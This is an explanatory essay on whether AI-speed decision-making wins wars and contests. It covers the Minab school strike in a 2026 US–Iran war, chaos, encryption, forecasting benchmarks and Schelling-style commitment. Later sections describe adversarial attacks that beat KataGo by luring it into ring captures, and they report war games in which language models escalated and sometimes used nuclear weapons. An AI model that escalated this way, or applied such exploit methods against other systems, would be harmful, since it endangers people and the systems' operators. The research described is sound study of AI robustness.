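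Air University reports that early in the war, Cooper said Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% since the first day and drone attacks by 83%. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American officers also argue that choosing new targets quickly kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. The drop in attacks fits that explanation, but Iran may also have been saving its weapons. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the drop came from AI rather than from the number of bombs.

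### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawks hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The school's building had once belonged to the military compound next door. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed a wall between the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the database used to choose targets. Later reviews of the building didn't correct that database either.

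President Trump said that Iran had hit the school, The Intercept (2026) reports. Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry by late November, but officials described them anonymously to Bloomberg. In their account, which Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relay, several failures combined:

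- The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalize the targets, and staff did in minutes work that had taken hours in earlier wars.
- The government had cut the teams that protect civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.
- Some officers expected Maven to notice outdated or conflicting intelligence, which it did not.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on precision warfare, called the strike a failure of fundamental targeting standards. Others put more of the blame on speed. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli argues that shortening the process removed the step in which someone would have had to confirm that nine-year-old data were still accurate.

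The database had been wrong for years, and nobody had corrected it even when there was no hurry. But a final check of recent images would probably have revealed the playground, and haste made that check less likely. Software could have helped. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and according to a person familiar with the work, it has already found anomalies. A military can use some of the time AI saves for checks like this instead of using all of it to strike more targets.

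### What the strikes achieved

Cooper said that American forces had met their military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. In June, Turse argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (2026) that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Cooper was describing the damage to Iran's forces, which was severe. The war's political aims depended on what Iran's leaders would do next, and the fighting continued for many months after the opening campaign.

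| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The first strikes kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son later succeeds him |
| 8 April | A ceasefire begins |
| June | The two governments sign a memorandum on ending the war |
| 8 July | Fighting resumes |
| September | Talks at the United Nations fail to settle the dispute |
| November | Attackers strike ships in the region at least 17 times |
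| 4 December | Iran repeats that the Strait of Hormuz will stay closed until the United States meets seven conditions |

About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait (Khaleej Times, *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break*, 2026). The United States responded to its closure by blockading Iran's ports, and Trump says the blockade is working well enough that he needs neither more strikes nor a deal (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). A blockade takes months to work, so choosing targets in seconds adds little to it.

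In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Faster targeting uses up a list sooner. A list of 13,000 targets lasts 130 days at 100 strikes a day, but only 13 days at 1,000 a day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. His criticism seems fair, but a slower campaign wouldn't necessarily have done better. It might have left Iran with more missiles and the strait just as dangerous. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the April ceasefire that it was too soon to tell whether the war had served American interests.

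### Does the faster side win?

The usual example of a campaign won by tempo is the German invasion of France in 1940, which the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser reconstructs in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*. The Allies had more tanks and artillery. German forces reached the Meuse at Sedan on 12 May, and French generals expected them to wait several days for heavy guns. The Germans crossed the next afternoon, using aircraft in place of the guns. The French began preparing a counterattack that evening but did not launch it until the following morning. By then German tanks were across the river, and they beat it back. A week later the Germans reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

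The French had less than a day to contain the crossing, and their decision cycle took longer than that. German commanders travelled near the front with radios and often acted without waiting for orders. But Frieser gives much of the credit to surprise. The best Allied troops had marched into Belgium to meet an attack they expected there, so a faster French staff would still have started with a mistaken view of the German plan. The following year the German army advanced just as boldly into the Soviet Union, but it outran its supplies, the Red Army replaced its enormous losses, and Germany lost the war.

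Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay give a more general reason for doubt in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a tool that makes predictions easy to produce, such as the probability that a shape in an image is a missile launcher. A decision also requires good data and judgment, by which they mean knowing which results are worth having. Businesses often have both, but in war the enemy hides and falsifies data, and leaders may disagree about what they are fighting for. They warn of "premature automation" when the goal is clear but the data are poor, which fits Minab fairly well. They expect opponents to attack each other's data and expect AI to make military organizations more complex.

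The two wrote before language models could draft a battle plan. If the DASH 3 results hold up outside a simulation, software can already weigh risk against fuel and time once a person has set the aim. People still set the aim in all of these cases, and the war on Iran shows how much can go wrong when they do.

Another critique, Homeland Security Newswire's *Untying the Ooda Loop*, argues that armies are merging observation and orientation into instant recognition to save time, and moving towards a process in which a program predicts and then acts on its own confidence score. Such a process would lose the feedback in Boyd's loop. Suppose 1% of the targets on a list are wrong and the first damage reports take a day. A staff that strikes 100 targets a day would make about one mistake before it could learn from the reports, and a staff that strikes 1,000 would make about ten.

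Instead of skipping the last of the six steps, a fast force can do its slow thinking beforehand, as programs in several games have done. Oktenli points to the American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when seven bombers dropped 14 bombs on two sites in about 25 minutes. Planners had matched each weapon to its target over the preceding years. He concedes that this was easier for a few fixed, well-studied sites than it would be for a campaign against thousands of targets.

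### When both sides automate

If each side's software responds to the other's within seconds, a small clash could grow before any leader hears of it. Trading programs set off a similar chain reaction in the flash crash, which an exchange stopped by pausing trading for five seconds. No equivalent authority can impose a pause on two armies, and each army has a reason to keep automating because it fears being slower than the other. The Pentagon's AI strategy says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning software that does not quite do what its makers intend.

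The most direct evidence comes from a war game at RAND, an American research organization, which Yuna Wong and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players commanded both crewed and autonomous forces in an imagined future crisis in East Asia. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines, which could affect how fast the fighting spread. This was a single game, and different players might have avoided the escalation.

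In later games, language models made the decisions. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of interaction among eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same model. All five models they tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

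These models played in turns, so their games measure aggression better than speed. People in war games can be reckless too. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and to 214 national security experts. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', though the models could be more aggressive.

Automation might also prevent a war. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz imagined the Cuban missile crisis with American ships programmed to fire on any vessel that crossed the blockade line. If Soviet leaders had believed this, they would have known that crossing meant war. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts his caveat that the Americans would have struggled to prove that humans no longer controlled the ships. The software might also have fired by accident.

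A mistake during the war on Iran nearly caused a clash with China. According to a CNN report relayed by Wattan News Agency, AI-generated intelligence wrongly indicated that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American officials discovered the error only after sending forces to make the ship submit to an inspection. The forces' travel time gave officials a chance to find the error, which an automatic missile launch would not have done.

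## What faster thinking cannot speed up or foresee

Faster software did not make American missiles fly faster, and it could not predict what Iran's leaders would do after the bombing. Limits like these are common outside war too. Some events stay unpredictable however much anyone calculates, and many useful things take months to do even after someone has worked out how.

### Chaos

A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in how it starts grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. Nobody can measure the temperature and wind everywhere exactly, so every forecast begins with a small error *ε*, which grows at some rate *λ*:

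error after *t* days = *ε* × e^(*λt*)

The forecast becomes useless once the error passes a certain size. Measuring *k* times more precisely postpones that moment by

extra time = ln *k* ÷ *λ*

Suppose errors double every two days, so that *λ* = ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.347 per day. Measurements 1,000 times more precise then add

6.91 ÷ 0.347 ≈ 20 days

To gain another 20 days, forecasters would have to improve their measurements by another factor of a thousand. In the real atmosphere, the same improvement would gain them even less time, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones.

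A faster computer does not reduce the errors in a weather forecast's starting measurements or slow their growth. It improves the forecast while the model of the atmosphere is crude, because it can divide the air into smaller boxes and still finish before the weather arrives. Once the model's errors are small compared with the measurement errors, extra speed only produces the same forecast sooner.

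*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to argue that even unlimited computing power would leave some abilities close to the human level. It puts the limit for weather simulations at about ten days, after which the local climate record predicts the weather better. Better instruments could extend that limit somewhat, but quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.

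The same limit applies to pinball, a much simpler system. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become one the size of a disk. Even a computer that thinks a million times faster than a person can't predict where the ball will be after that.

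Averages are often easier to predict than single events. No one can forecast the weather in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems, long-run averages also shift unpredictably.

The best reply is that getting one's way rarely requires predicting a chaotic system far ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that control usually means avoiding situations that demand a genius's precision. Another, on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, expects a capable planner to choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. The Allies planned this way in 1944. They could not know in May what the weather would be in June, so they prepared to land in Normandy on any of several days with suitable tides and made the decision at the last moment.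 They postponed the landings by a day because of a storm.

Frequent corrections also reduce the need for foresight. A pinball player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would have to predict only one bounce at a time, during which the uncertainty grows fivefold instead of 244-million-fold. A faster thinker can make such corrections more often, as long as its sensors and controls keep up. So chaos limits long-range planning but can make a short decision cycle more valuable. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that these limits would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. That may be true, since human planners face the same limits, but steering a chaotic system requires some way to act on it, which nobody has for a storm.

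### Problems made hard on purpose

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and a *brute-force* attacker tries possible keys until one works. An *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, and the attacker has to try half of them on average. Adding ten bits multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough to cancel a thousandfold increase in the attacker's speed.

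| Key length | Average search time at a trillion keys a second | At 1,000 times that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 10 hours | 36 seconds |
| 66 bits | 427 days | 10 hours |
| 128 bits | 5 billion billion years | 5 million billion years |

An American encryption standard of the 1970s used 56-bit keys, and 128 bits is common today. A longer key adds far more work for the attacker than for the defender. In AES, the most widely used standard, going from 128 bits to 256 takes the defender about 40% more work, because the data goes through 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, but it makes the attacker's search for the key 2¹²⁸ times as long.

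An attacker trying encryption keys cannot tell whether it is getting closer, because a key with one wrong bit is no more useful than a random guess. Choosing the next key cleverly therefore does not help, whereas a chess program can improve a mediocre move by searching a little further.

A better method can help far more than a faster computer. If someone found a way to recover a key in the square root of the usual number of steps, as a large quantum computer could in principle, a 128-bit key would take 2⁶⁴ steps, which the computer in the table could complete in seven months. This method would remove half of the key's bits of protection, whereas a thousandfold gain in speed removes ten bits whatever the key's length.

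AI has started to help search for such methods. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find an attack on the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to withstand quantum computers. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that the method is faster in theory, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. At realistic lengths it is far slower than existing attacks, and it also needs a quantum computer. Three other papers released with the attack increased Anthropic's confidence in a related family of codes.

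On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) gave a more worrying but vaguer warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. British officials said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published results, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026). The NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and experts quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* said current encryption was not broken.

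Even so, replacing weak encryption takes much longer than finding the weakness. American officials hope to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption by 2031. Meanwhile, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that intelligence agencies are collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a message has to stay secret for twenty years, an attacker who collects it now has that long to break the encryption.

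An intruder can also avoid the mathematics by obtaining a key or password, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

### Waiting for the world

Many projects involve steps outside the computer that faster thinking cannot shorten. Builders usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its design strength, and a seed's growth rate does not depend on the intelligence of the person who planted it.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what powerful AI could achieve, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei applies an idea from economics to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence may likewise add little once something else is scarce. Marginal Revolution reprints the passage in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

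He identifies five things that could be scarce or slow, and *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator of his argument, summarizes them. Experiments take time. Some problems need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too complex to work out by thought alone. People may resist a change, or a project may depend on them. The laws of physics also set limits that no intelligence can remove.

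Suppose a plant breeder spends a week choosing which wheat plants to cross, then waits 17 weeks for the crop. Five generations take 90 weeks. A machine that chose instantly would cut this only to 85. Faster decisions likewise gain little when other steps take up most of a decision cycle.

But the machine might need fewer generations. The breeder could plant a thousand different crosses side by side and learn far more from each crop, but this would take a thousand plots. A simulation could reject most of the bad crosses before anyone planted them. A reader replying to Amodei in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects more generally that AI systems much smarter and more numerous than people might speed up the bottlenecks he describes or find ways around them.

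Sony's table tennis robot could learn in a simulator because engineers understand how a ball flies and bounces. Nobody has an equally good model of how the human body responds to a new drug, so a fast thinker still has to wait for trials to supply the missing data. Running trials in parallel shortens the wait only if they don't depend on each other's results.

Amodei expects a large gain despite these limits. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, roughly a tenfold speedup. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the other factors will still limit the pace. The tenfold figure is his judgment, and a reader who expects simulation to improve quickly could reasonably choose a higher one.

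Faster thinking does not shorten the wait for events in the outside world. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a FutureSearch AI system whether a new project would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons included the need for late-stage trials and regulatory approval, and the difficulty of persuading people to use a nasal spray regularly for a mild illness. Producing the forecast in five seconds would not speed up the trials, the approval or the public's adoption of the spray.

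A program working on a mathematical proof can propose a step, check it and try another without waiting for a crop to grow or a regulator to decide. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A cure for a disease might need equally difficult reasoning, but researchers would still have to test it in patients.

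### Forecasting what people will do

Most strategies depend more on an opponent's choices than on the weather. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle, which would make people harder to manipulate. They leave the question open because the chaos seen in single neurons may not affect decisions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human slowness explains why machines dominate chess but is irrelevant in most other areas. Where a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. They also expect that much forecasting error is irreducible, because chance affects the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict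 that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared teams of AI systems, or bots, with teams of its best human forecasters since 2024. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages in the middle column. The last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have assigned to the correct answer if the professionals had assigned it 50%.

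| Season | Bots' score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The professionals' leads in 2026 are small enough to be due to luck. Individually, they still did slightly better, and four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. The questions ranged from geopolitics to petrol prices, so the results are only a rough test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in the spring the professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had to answer in the last hour and a half. The bots produced forecasts of similar quality in much less time.

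An AI system won another Metaculus competition, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and that the cup covers only four months. Good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over several years.

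A third comparison is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with people whose last predictions were two years old. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself concedes that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

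For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, also found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price, so a system that copied it would look about as good as an expert.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with expert forecasters without clearly passing them. But the bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year, and results from the next year or two will be a better test of whether they stop at the experts' level.

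Alexander estimates how much room remains in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He considers it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best people. Using earlier advances in forecasting and chess as guides, he imagines a market that puts an event at 50% when the event is in fact going to happen. The best possible AI would, on average, put it at between 54% and 62%. These are rough analogies, as he says himself, but the gain is larger than it looks. A forecaster that always answered either 64% or 36%, and was right to do so, would give the actual outcome an average of

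0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 54%

It would pick the right side 64% of the time in a market that priced every question at 50%. That would be very useful to someone who could place hundreds of bets, but much less useful to a government deciding once whether to start a war.

One developer at the forecasting company Preseen used an AI system to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander attributes such results partly to speed and diligence, since a person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced bet, while an AI system can cover hundreds of markets a week. The developer did not expect to repeat this result, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest.

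Strategy also depends on conditional forecasts, at which AI has been weaker. One example in Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) is how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the article, they did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

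A government considering a blockade needs to know how its opponent would respond. The opponent can hide its intentions, or change them if it learns what the forecast says. Tournament questions about petrol prices or nasal sprays don't pose this problem, so good scores on them may overstate how well an AI system would predict an enemy's actions.

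## How a slower opponent can hold its own

A fast thinker gains little from predicting its opponent perfectly if the opponent will not give way. A slower party can sometimes deliberately commit itself to not giving way. It can also look for a mistake that its opponent makes no matter how fast it thinks, avoid contests that reward speed, or use a fast machine of its own.

### Giving up the power to reconsider

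In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. The table gives example payoffs, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the game of chicken, each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes how a driver can win by removing the steering wheel. If the second driver sees this happen, they must choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10), so they swerve, and thinking a thousand times faster would only lead them to the same decision sooner.

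The first driver has made a *commitment*. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

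In several of Schelling's examples, slowness is an advantage. A board of directors that cannot meet again for months may authorize its agent to pay no more than $16,000, so the agent cannot raise the offer. There is no point in threatening someone who is known to be out of reach. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which gave the pirates less to gain from demanding it. A slow party can take a year to adopt such a rule and then apply it instantly.

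Customs about ownership can protect a slow party in a similar way. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes two people who can each claim a valuable object or leave it to the other. If everyone expects the first person to have it, the second does best to leave it alone, however quickly they could grab it. Without that expectation, suppose the object is worth 99 and each person loses 1 if they fight over it. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each claims the object 99% of the time, and their expected losses from fighting cancel out their expected gains.

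### When commitment fails

Speed becomes valuable again if both sides can commit during the contest. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. The first firm offer then wins, so a machine that can make one in a millisecond beats a person who needs a minute. To hold its own, the slower party has to bind itself before the contest starts.

Both parties may also commit before either hears from the other. In Schelling's example, two people bargaining by letter can commit to incompatible prices and make no sale, while two drivers who both commit to going straight in a game of chicken crash.

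The other side also has to see the commitment and believe it. If the second driver thinks there is a chance *p* that the first will go straight, the expected payoffs are

going straight: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*

swerving: −*p*

The second driver does better to swerve once *p* is above 10%, so a threat of disaster can work even on someone who mostly doubts it. If each driver lost only 2 in a crash, swerving would be better only if *p* were above 50%.

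Even a real commitment may have a loophole. The seller of the house could pay the other party to the bet a small sum to cancel it, and a faster opponent might find such a loophole sooner.

### The tyranny of the weak

A player who can use only simple strategies is committed in a similar way. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, studied two players who repeat the same game endlessly. One can use any strategy, while the other can use only a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton's current state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. The automaton must also be "connected", meaning that the opponent can bring it from any state to any other. This rules out automata that punish one early mistake for ever.

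Gilboa and Samet proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such automaton. Roughly, the player experiments until it knows how the automaton behaves, then plays the best reply. Mistakes along the way don't lower its payoff, because only the long-run average counts.

The weaker player can predict that the stronger one will play the best reply to its automaton, so it can choose an automaton for which that reply suits the weaker player. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail.

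The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this, with the payoffs from Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. An automaton could alternately defect and cooperate as long as its opponent cooperates. After any defection by the opponent, it would defect for five rounds and then start again.

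| Stronger player's strategy | Stronger player's average | Automaton's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Defect whenever the automaton cooperates | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

The stronger player's best reply to this automaton is to always cooperate, even though this earns only half of the 3 points it would get if both players always cooperated. More thought cannot raise that score.

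The blackmail works only because the stronger player always plays the best reply. If the stronger player could commit first to defecting against any automaton designed to get more than an equal share, the weaker player would do better to choose one that cooperated.

The theorem concerns how complicated a strategy can be, not how soon a player moves, but another result from Fortnow and Whang bears on speed. They describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until its opponent plays one particular sequence of moves. With 31 states, the sequence can be 30 moves long, and finding it can take more than 2³⁰, or about a billion, rounds. Each round needs a move from both players, so if the slower one moves once a minute, a billion rounds take about 2,000 years, no matter how fast the other thinks.

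The weaker player can't gain from blackmail in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* proves that the stronger player can then hold any automaton to its guaranteed minimum payoff. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. An automaton playing this game can't reward or punish its opponent, and it loses every round once the opponent has learned its pattern.

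A weaker player does better if the opponent also has limits. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied zero-sum games between two automata of different sizes. As both grow, the larger one's advantage disappears, even if its size is the square of the other's. The smaller automaton can pick its pattern of play at random, and the larger one still has too few states to recognize all the possible patterns.

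### A flaw that more search did not repair

Go is a zero-sum game, so a slower player has to beat the machine. This seemed hopeless after 2016, when the program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. He later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated" (quoted in CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, 2023).

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a way to beat KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo. They trained an attacking program against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not read the network's weights.

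The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this. The researchers then trained a new attacker the same way against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It built a small group of stones, lured KataGo into surrounding the group with a ring, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

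Training this attacker took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Even a novice could beat the attacker. The table shows how it did as KataGo searched longer.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Examining 10 million takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker examined only 600, so in the last row KataGo examined almost 17,000 times as many positions and still lost most of the games. With 50 games, its true loss rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

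More search helped in some cases. Wang and colleagues tested ten board positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after examining 1,600 positions. When it examined 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. But in five board positions from games in which KataGo had searched more deeply, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, then studied the attacker's games and used the method without a computer's help. Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to the Financial Times, but won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

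People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this flaw before. A computer found it by practicing as much as it needed against an opponent that never changed. A government or an army would rarely get such practice against a real enemy. But Pelrine also beat another program, Leela Zero, with the same method, so someone might learn an attack by practicing on a copy of one program and then use it against another that they can't copy.

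Ismail (2022) proves in *Political economy of superhuman AI* that no machine can be superhuman at every game if people can read its strategy, always find the best reply and keep their own choice unpredictable. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total prize grows each time a player continues, and whoever stops gets the larger share. People usually continue for a while, so a machine that stops at once earns less than an average person. If the machine continues, a person who has read its strategy can stop just before it does.

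We can infer little about a slow opponent from the result, because it assumes that the person can work out the best reply. In Go, finding that reply took the attacking program the equivalent of more than 2,000 days of computing on one graphics processor.

### Repairing the flaw

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with a ring. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a repaired version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

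Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained KataGo over nine rounds, and in each round an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. They also built a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. The next table shows how well newly trained attackers did against programs that examined 65,536 positions per move. The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research.

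| Program | Won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences. All four attackers captured some form of ring. The differences between these rings look minor to people, who can easily avoid the trap, but a defence against one form did not reliably work against the others.

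More search let KataGo beat some attackers. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

KataGo could not learn during these matches. Tseng and colleagues suggest building programs that update themselves while an opponent is still looking for a weakness. The slower side could then exploit a flaw only until the program learned to avoid it. Decoys would likewise work against an AI intruder only until it learned to avoid them.

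### Bidding less against a machine

People can also lose by staying in a contest too long. In an all-pay auction, both bidders pay what they bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points and your rival leads by 100 to 95. You lose 95 if you stop, but only 5 if you bid 105 and win. Your rival then faces the same choice, so the bids can rise far above the value of the prize.

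In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) tested whether the way a rival is described changes how far people escalate. They recruited 1,395 people in Britain and preregistered their main analysis. The participants formed 1,033 pairs, 362 of two people and 671 of a person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 auctions in real time, raising the price in steps of 5.

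Ferraz and Houf varied what participants were told about their opponent separately from who the opponent was, without lying to anyone. The opponent was a person, an AI agent that had learned to imitate people, or an AI agent that had learned to play as well as it could. Some participants were told exactly what they faced, some were told it was one of two types, and some read only that they had "an opponent". Participants who read only "an opponent" and faced a person had a median price of 56.2 points. The table shows how each description changed the median, regardless of the actual opponent.

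| The opponent was, or might be | Change in price (points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A human | +6.7 | Yes |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | Yes |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | No |
| "An AI", with no details | −3.2 | No |

A drop of this size can matter to both bidders. If the final bids are 55 and 50, they pay a total of 105 points for a prize worth 100, compared with 85 points if the bids are 45 and 40.

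The description mainly changed how often people raised their own bid while already ahead, and did not clearly change how often they bid again after being outbid. Ferraz and Houf had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the change in price.

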